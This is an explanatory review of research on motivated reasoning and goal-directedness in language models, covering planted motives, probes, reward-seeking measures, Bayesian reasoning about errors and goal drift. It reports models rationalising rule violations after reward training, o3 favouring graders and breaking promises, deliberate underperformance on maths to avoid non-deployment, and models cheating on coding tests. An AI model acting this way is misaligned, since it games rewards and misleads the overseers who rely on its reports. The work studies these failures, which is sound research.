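Researchers can give a model a directional motive, which is a reason to prefer one answer, rather than raise the stakes for being right. They then know which answer the model has a reason to favour, whereas in an ordinary failure they have to guess which answer it favours, if any. This lets them see how the model reasons towards that answer and whether their tests detect the bias. The planted motive serves as a positive control, a case where the effect is present on purpose. If a test misses a planted motive, its failure to find one in an ordinary error is weak evidence that none was there.

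Experimenters have given models a reason to prefer one answer in three main ways. They can put a hint in the prompt that points to one option. They can reward one kind of answer in training, then test whether the model still favours it when told not to. Or they can teach the model something false about which answers its judge rates highly, which affects the model's answers only if it already tailors them to that judge.

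### A hint in the prompt

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions on algebra, science, common sense and academic subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint for each option in turn. The models always chose the most probable next token, so chance could not make the runs differ. Suppose a model answers A without a hint. The researchers would label its answers to the hinted versions as follows:

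| Option hinted | Answer with hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Motivated |
| B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | Aligned |

Models seldom switched to an option the hint had not named, so most switches were probably due to the hint and not just to a change in the prompt.

The hint was an expert's opinion, a formatting tag that marked one option as correct, or a ready-made answer in the model's own turn. The ready-made answer produced the largest number of motivated cases. It is also the closest to self-correction, because the model sees an answer that it seems to have given. But that version of the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, while the others asked it to think step by step. Asking for an explanation encourages the model to defend the answer already there, which may account for some of the difference.

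Models followed hints least on algebra and most on common-sense questions. This fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it, because it is harder to make a plausible case for a wrong answer in algebra. In one science question, Qwen3-8B answered A without a hint and B when a tag marked B as correct. Its trace gave reasons for B but never mentioned the tag.

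Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes to predict the labels from the models' internal states. Just before the trace began, the probes separated motivated cases from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. At the end of the trace, the probes had the easier task of separating motivated cases from aligned ones, because the answer already reveals the resistant cases. They did better at this than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole trace, though the difference was clear for only two of the three models.

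Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B, on academic questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, probes could also identify the hinted option at the end when the model had not followed the hint, so their accuracy there doesn't show that the hint affected the answer.

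The label "motivated" covers any switch to the hinted option, whatever the reason. A model that defers to an expert may be treating the expert's opinion as evidence, which is sensible if experts are usually right. The probes may also be detecting how plausible the model finds the hinted option rather than a motive, because the hint names the option the model would have chosen anyway in aligned cases and a different one in motivated cases. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on. A cleaner experiment would give the model a reason to prefer an answer without giving it evidence about whether that answer is true.

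### A reward in training

Training can give a model a reason to prefer one answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train five versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests. Two others advised on choices between a guaranteed, middling outcome and a gamble, and the researchers rewarded one for recommending the guaranteed outcome and the other for recommending the gamble. The last two advised on choices between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, and the researchers again rewarded one for each option. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, and the researchers used the highest-scoring responses as examples of what to do and the lowest-scoring ones as examples of what to avoid.

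The researchers then tested each version with a prompt containing principles that required the opposite of what training had rewarded. As training went on, the models followed these principles less and increasingly distorted them in their traces to fit the rewarded answer. One model, told to seek the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff and played down the larger one by saying "I may not even need it in a year". Another reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

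Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning in each trace from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 traces from one setting, matching the model's rating exactly on 27 and coming within one point on 46. Rationalisations in the traces sometimes misled weaker automated readers into approving violations that they had flagged when shown only the answer.

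Rewarding opposite choices controls for a general preference for caution. Such a preference could explain why the model distorted a principle that favoured risk, but not why it distorted one that favoured safety. Versions of the same model did both, depending on the reward. The quiz experiment used the same design, and people rated the same man differently depending on whether he was a future partner or opponent.

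A second control changed the wording of the prompt. The main experiment's prompt asked the model what it believed the correct response was before it worked through the principles, which tends to encourage it to justify a decision it has already made. Howe and Carroll repeated the test with a prompt that only told the model to follow the principles rigorously. The models complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning still rose, though less smoothly.

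The ratings are less reliable. Gemini was given the principles along with the reasoning, so it may have rated some traces as motivated mainly because they led to a violation. The ratings did rise closely with the violations. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, on a single small model.

They distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the trace does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A trace can accurately record a biased process. If the shop manager's model searched only for reasons to accept 398 and wrote them all down, its trace would be faithful but still motivated. Researchers therefore can't rule out motivated reasoning by showing that a trace influenced the answer.

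The main gap in applying this to self-correction is that these models resisted instructions rather than evidence. Recommending the smaller payoff today breaks a rule in the prompt, but it isn't a factual mistake that the model could find by checking. Training that makes a model break such a rule might not make it overlook that 17 × 4 is 68.

### A belief about who is judging

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training had already given models a motive to seek high scores. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's responses. A model that tries to score well behaves the same as one that tries to serve its users, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. To tell the two apart, the researchers taught models that the grader rewards something other than what users want.

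They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of double quotes when graders prefer them − rate of double quotes when users prefer them

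If the first copy used double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed its users would have a negative gap.

Each part of this design removes an alternative explanation. The researchers instilled the belief by training because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its prompt, or recognise it as a test. The training documents described what graders and users liked but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The design also gave graders and users opposing preferences, because a model that learned only that graders liked double quotes might infer that users did too, and use them for the users' sake.

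Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The change across versions was much smaller when the conflict was between two of those three, so later versions had not just become more responsive to preferences in general.

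Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

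The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents. So learning that graders reward finishing the task changed little, but learning that they reward honesty made the model keep the promise. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

Højmark and colleagues also ran positive controls. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership, and checked whether the method could tell which was which. It identified all three on short programming tasks. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers put this down to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research,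 an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap was 86 points in one and 15 in the other, compared with 33 and 2 in the models they were made from.

The trend in o3 comes from one training run, and the researchers had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked reliably. On a new model, they could not tell whether a gap of zero meant that the model had no motive or that the documents had not worked.

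The documents gave o3 a belief rather than a motive. Its tendency to please the grader must have come from earlier training, and the belief only directed that tendency towards an answer the researchers had chosen. This makes the design more like ordinary failures than one that uses a hint. Researchers could adapt it by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward keeping a first answer while users want mistakes corrected, teaching another copy the reverse, and then asking both to check the same naturally made errors, mixed with right answers. If the first copy corrected far fewer errors but could still recognise them in other people's work, a lack of ability would be an unlikely explanation.

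### Motives borrowed from studies of people

Psychologists know how to give people a directional motive, meaning a reason to prefer one conclusion, and the same methods might work on models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of American political opinion with ten models from five developers. The original studies had 8,558 participants. In one, people read about an energy law and were usually told which party supported it. Some expected to have to justify their party allegiance later, which moved their opinions towards their party's position. Others expected to have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to motivate them to be accurate but had no clear effect.

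The models read the same material and gave numerical ratings. Pate and colleagues compared the average answers of models and people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both rank the experimental conditions in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The highest tau for opinions was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most were below 0.3. In a study of fracking and carbon nanotubes, politicised claims about the science reduced people's support for the technologies, but nearly all the models expressed support in every condition.

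Two of the studies also asked for ratings of the arguments on each side. Among people, support for a policy was highest in the conditions where they rated the arguments for it as much stronger than those against, with a tau of 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. When models gave only numbers, this link was weaker in all of them than in people. Asking models for their reasons usually strengthened it, but did not make their opinions more like people's.

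Many models declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies. In the energy law study, Claude 3 Haiku had high rates of missing answers only when asked to justify a party allegiance. The planted motive in that study affected whether the model answered, and comparing only the answers it gave would miss this effect.

The mismatch most likely arose because the method failed to give the models a motive. Unlike people who expect to justify their party allegiance, a model without a party has no conclusion to protect. Pate and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the fracking and nanotube study with models assigned a party, an age, an income and other characteristics. The models' answers still bore little relation to people's, with every tau below 0.24. But a model told that it is a Republican may only be imitating one. Describing a motive that works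 on people in a prompt does not necessarily give it to the model, as with the promised outcomes that failed to improve models' writing.

### Looking for the same signs in ordinary errors

The experiments with rewards and graders are good evidence that models can reason or act in favour of a particular answer, but not that ordinary failures of self-correction arise this way. Ten rounds of reward for one answer may create a much stronger motive than any a model normally has, and nobody rewarded the manager's model for answering 398. Researchers can still use these experiments to identify signs to look for in errors that models make without a planted motive.

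A model might prefer an answer because it settled on it before it started reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for this in five small models without giving them hints. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer to yes-or-no questions from its internal state just before it began reasoning. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

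| Task | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where a trace made little difference to accuracy, so an early answer may mean only that the question was easy enough to answer at once. The model was also not necessarily attached to its early answer. When the researchers replaced the trace with one containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions it had got right.

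A reasoning trace that rationalises an answer is also weak evidence that the model had a motive for preferring it. Cox and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, and some models then invented facts to support those answers, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered models' decisions about whether to use a tool such as a search engine, and the models often justified the altered decision in their traces. In both cases the researchers imposed the outcome, and the models justified it without needing a prior reason to want it.

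Ordinary errors can show the same pattern. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that its user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and long reasoning traces hardly helped. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about internal states, to examine 22 of the responses just before the recommendation. The second model read "walk" in 15 of them, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. These numbers are small, but they suggest that Qwen3-8B leaned towards walking early and that further reasoning occasionally changed its answer. Nothing gave the model a reason to prefer that answer. It probably associated short distances with walking and failed to consider where the car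 was, either because it lacked the ability or because it had the ability and didn't use it.

Bias can also develop after a model starts reasoning. Duszenko (2026) found in *Sycophantic Anchors* that when small reasoning models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the agreement built up gradually during the trace. A model can therefore have a directional motive without giving an early answer, and an early answer alone isn't enough to show that it has one.

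One-sided scrutiny is a better sign, because it depends on which answer is convenient. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* describes it in people, who give more weight to evidence for their beliefs than to equally informative evidence against them. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) proposes looking for two forms of it in AI agents that analyse data. In asymmetric search, the agent works harder when a result is unfavourable. In asymmetric updating, it uses the same data differently depending on whether the result is favourable.

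A model that checks unwelcome answers more often than welcome ones can produce biased results even if every check is fair. Suppose a model prefers order totals that fall within a budget. It makes 200 addition errors, 100 that wrongly put the total within the budget and 100 that wrongly put it over. Each check catches half of the remaining errors. If the model checks totals within the budget once and totals over it three times, 50 of the first kind of error survive but only 12 or 13 of the second. About 80% of the surviving errors then wrongly put the total within the budget, even though the model never ignored an error it found.

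To look for this in ordinary errors, researchers could give a model the same orders with randomly chosen budgets, then count the checks in each trace and record the direction of the remaining errors. The prompt should say that the budgets give no information about whether a total is correct. Otherwise, if managers usually set budgets that cover their orders, a total over the budget is some evidence of a mistake and a good reason to check again. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* sets a similar series of requirements. Changing the story while keeping the numbers fixed is enough to show that the framing matters. Showing that the agent leans towards what it already believed requires a separate measure of its beliefs, and showing motivated reasoning requires evidence from each step of the analysis.

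Counting written checks will miss any that the model makes without writing them down, so the direction of the uncorrected errors is the more reliable measure. Neither measure would reveal choice-supportive bias, because that bias should favor keeping a first total of 408 as much as one of 398.

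## What a failure to revise says about a model's goals

An observer who sees a model confirm a wrong total can mistake the cause in two ways, both of which lead to the wrong remedy. The observer may see a goal where there is only a habit or a lack of skill, for example by deciding that the shop manager's model was trying to get the order approved when it had merely failed to recheck 17 × 4. Or the observer may blame a lack of skill when the model could have found the error but a goal kept it from doing so.

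A goal here means an outcome that a model works towards in different situations and by different means. Attachment to a first answer is not a goal in this sense, because the model favours whatever it happened to say first, and a new conversation has no earlier answer to favour.

### Reading too much or too little into behaviour

Before concluding that a model keeps a wrong answer because it has a certain goal, researchers need to work out how often a model without that goal would keep the same answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) draws a warning for research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with human intentions, from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words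 creatively. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Most researchers had never worked out what the signing would look like if the apes were just making signs until food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model's goal made it look less capable than it was. Researchers gave the model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it had without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning trace that it needed to underperform. Anyone who saw only the answers would have thought it was bad at maths. Because the goal came from the prompt,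 the result doesn't show that the model would hide its ability without being given a goal.

### How far one uncorrected error should shift belief

A model's failure to correct an error is evidence of a goal only if the goal makes that failure more likely than the other explanations do. The table gives invented probabilities of two results for the manager's model. In the authorship result, the model corrects 398 in a colleague's working but keeps it in its own. In the budget result, it keeps 398 when the budget is 400 dollars and corrects it when the budget is 500 dollars, whoever wrote the working.

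| Explanation | Belief at the start | Chance of keeping its own 398 | Chance of the authorship result | Chance of the budget result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | 50% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Unused ability | 30% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Attachment to its first answer | 15% | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| Goal of staying within budget | 5% | 90% | 10% | 80% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the goal after one uncorrected error is 0.05 × 0.90 ÷ 0.895, or about 5%, the same as before. The 0.895 is the sum of the corresponding products for all four explanations.

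| Explanation | At the start | After one uncorrected error | If the authorship result follows | If the budget result follows instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | 50% | 53% | 10% | 26% |
| Unused ability | 30% | 27% | 41% | 27% |
| Attachment to its first answer | 15% | 15% | 47% | 7% |
| Goal of staying within budget | 5% | 5% | 2% | 40% |

The authorship result triples our belief that the model is attached to its conclusion. But it lowers our belief that the model has the goal of fitting the order within the budget, because a model with that goal should also accept a total of 398 from a colleague. Our belief in the goal rises sharply only if the model keeps that total when the author changes and drops it when the budget changes.

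Even then, the probability that the model has the goal is below 50%, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the number 400 sometimes distracts a weak model from its arithmetic, so that a capability limit would produce the budget result 20% of the time instead of 5%. The probability of the goal then rises to only 22%. The example also leaves out the stranger explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows.

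### Measuring whether a model uses its abilities

It would be easier to estimate these probabilities if researchers knew how well a model could do when it made full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure around this comparison. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

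goal-directedness = (achieved − random) ÷ (possible − random)

"Achieved" is the model's average score on a task, "random" is the average score of an agent acting at random, and "possible" is what the model would average if it used its abilities fully. A value of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than random. A value above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

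The tasks use three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
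- Plan and execute: build those two towers as well, while some actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appear.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested the component abilities separately to work out what was possible. For information gathering, they asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation in which they added errors of this kind to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. For the other tasks, they also measured how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it evaluated them, whether it picked the best one, and whether it could build a tower on request.

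Suppose, with invented numbers, that four blocks are 10, 9, 7 and 6 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the tallest possible tower is 19 cm. A model's measuring errors imply that it could average 18.8 cm, but it averages 17.9. Its goal-directedness is:

(17.9 − 16) ÷ (18.8 − 16) = 1.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.68

A model that is worse at measuring might be able to average only 17.2 cm. If it does average 17.2 cm, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter.

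Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering or combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that chance could explain the gap. All the models took fewer measurements when finding the heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in a single conversation.

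Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured abilities allowed.

The tested versions date from 2024 and early 2025, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies. In the earlier example, the model should be able to correct 48 errors but corrects 12, so its goal-directedness is 12 ÷ 48, or 0.25, if random revisions would correct none.

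### What a shortfall leaves open

A score of 0.25 would mean that the model makes poor use of its ability to correct errors. It would not show that the model has a competing goal, because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurement.

A high score can be misleading too, because if a model holds back on the separate ability tests as well, researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

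In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise the more basic objection that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that any score describes how well a system fits the observer's formal model of goals. Their main example is a mouse in a maze that may be looking for cheese. An observer might compare its path with the best path to the cheese, but if every path leads to the same place, a mouse wandering at random would look like one pursuing the cheese perfectly.

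They accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle such cases, because it accounts for the agent's abilities. When nothing the mouse does makes a difference, the score it could achieve equals the score it would get by acting randomly, so the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

Another of their objections, that the same behaviour can fit several goals, is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A model that keeps 398 might similarly favour totals below 400, answers that please the manager, or whatever ends the conversation soonest. The objection matters little in the block tasks, where the researchers specify the goal exactly, but it does matter for goals that nobody assigned. Experiments can narrow the possibilities. For instance, researchers could separate a preference for low totals from a tendency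 to please by having the manager hope that the order exceeds 400 dollars so that she qualifies for a discount.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that goals are harder to infer when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The block tasks avoid this problem because they involve only one agent, but in a conversation the model's answer may depend on its prediction of what the manager wants.

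Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a model solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is a reason to doubt that a goal leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, but it is weaker evidence against probes, which read a network's activity while it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard would still allow measures of goal-directedness, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

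In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes to judge an agent by what it seemed to believe. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid, one step at a time. The probes decoded a rough map from its internal state, including the apparent positions of the agent, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many of the failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. However, some of the agreement is probably due to chance, because the agent had only four possible moves.

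### Consistent errors and random errors

If a goal favours one kind of answer, a model's errors should lean the same way each time it attempts a question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is consistent in this way, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model calculates the manager's total in ten new conversations, and we measure its error as the average squared distance from the correct answer, 408. If it answers 398 every time, it is always 10 too low, so its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 0. If it answers 398 five times and 418 five times, its average answer is 408, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. The total error is 100 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the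 second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software problems and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between attempts. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

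*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different reason for the link with long reasoning, which may come from the questions and not from the models. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support almost any of them.

Errors must lean consistently in one direction to be evidence of a goal that favours one answer, because errors scattered evenly around 408 give no sign of a preference. But the answers don't have to be identical. A model that tries to stay within budget might answer 398 once and 388 the next time, which adds variance even though both errors serve the goal. Variance can also make up a large share of the error without ruling out a goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, notes that a model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if those errors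 were mostly random.

A consistent lean toward one answer also doesn't show that a model favours it. A model that has wrongly learned that 17 × 4 is 58 will answer 398 to 17 × 24 every time, even though it has no preference for that total. RobertM gives the example of a broken model that produces the same output whatever the question, which the measure would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, agreed. In Jo's car-wash experiment, the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer without any reason to prefer it.

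The method also works only when the right answer is known. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

### What would support a goal beyond the last answer

Persistence within a single conversation is weak evidence of a goal, because a model may just be continuing the pattern it sees. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while news and messages urged them to reduce emissions. Over 30 steps, all the newer models followed the profit instruction almost perfectly. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its instructions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximising profit. Someone who saw only the later steps might have concluded that Qwen3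 had a goal of cutting emissions.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that supports this reading. Researchers filled conversations with examples of an agent giving meaningless replies. The more examples they included, the further agents strayed from their instructions, even though repeating nonsense serves no goal.

A fresh start removes this influence. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), Schulz and Scheuber define it as a new conversation in which only what is in the model's weights carries over. If the manager's model has a lasting goal of keeping orders within budget, it should favour low totals again in a new conversation, before it has given any answer. A model that had learned the wrong product would also repeat its error after a fresh start, but it should give 398 whatever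 the budget is.

The preference should also persist when the task or wording changes. A model that favors staying within budget should make similar errors with invoices and travel costs, and when the prompt states the budget in words instead of figures. Arghal and colleagues made this kind of check by rotating and reflecting their grids. The changes had no significant effect on the agent's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

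Changing actions to suit the situation is stronger evidence of a goal, because a habit usually produces the same action even when it is useless. When a locked door blocked the way, Arghal and colleagues' agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Researchers therefore have to change the situation to see what an action is for. In the shop order example, they could tell the model that the boxes cost 408 dollars and ask for the full bill, including a delivery charge. A model with a goal of staying within budget might leave out the charge or invent a discount, whereas one that had only got 17 × 4 wrong would have no reason to.

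Behavior driven by a goal should also depend on how much its outcome is worth. Everitt and colleagues cite the distinction in psychology between goal-directed actions, which depend on this value, and habits, which are fairly insensitive to it. If the manager says the budget no longer matters, a goal of staying within it should stop affecting the total. Højmark and colleagues used the same principle when they changed what models believed graders reward.

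Even a model's response to consequences is hard to interpret, because the model can produce it by continuing a familiar story. A prompt about a worried manager with a tight budget, for example, may make a happy ending more likely. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in them, and none had ruled out this kind of extrapolation from training text. Letting the model discover the consequences through its own actions can reduce this risk. For example, a simulated payment system could reject orders over 400 dollars, with no mention of a budget or the manager's hopes.

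### Why this matters for training

AI safety researchers worry that training may produce a model with aims of its own, because developers reward what a model does, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, which looks like success as long as the coin is there.

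Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from what training rewards and how far those rewards depart from what developers intended. If training rewards confident answers that stay the same when a user questions them, a model that keeps its answer of 398 may be doing what it learned to do. Hägele and colleagues worry that badly specified rewards will account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable.

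A goal in the model's weights would be more serious than attachment to an answer, because every copy of the model would have it in every conversation. The errors it caused would add up in one direction instead of cancelling out, and the model might have a reason to hide them. Menon and colleagues point out that the risk of deception is currently limited because agents struggle to stick to a goal over long tasks. Training that makes models more reliable on long tasks could remove this limit.

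As models improve, lack of skill becomes a less plausible explanation for mistakes on easy problems. In the invented example, if we ruled out a capability limit from the start, the probability that the model has the goal would be 11% after one uncorrected error, instead of 5%. The most likely explanation, at 57%, would still be that the model had the ability to correct the error but didn't use it. So even a very capable model's failure to correct a simple sum would justify further tests, but it wouldn't be enough to conclude that the model has a goal of its own.
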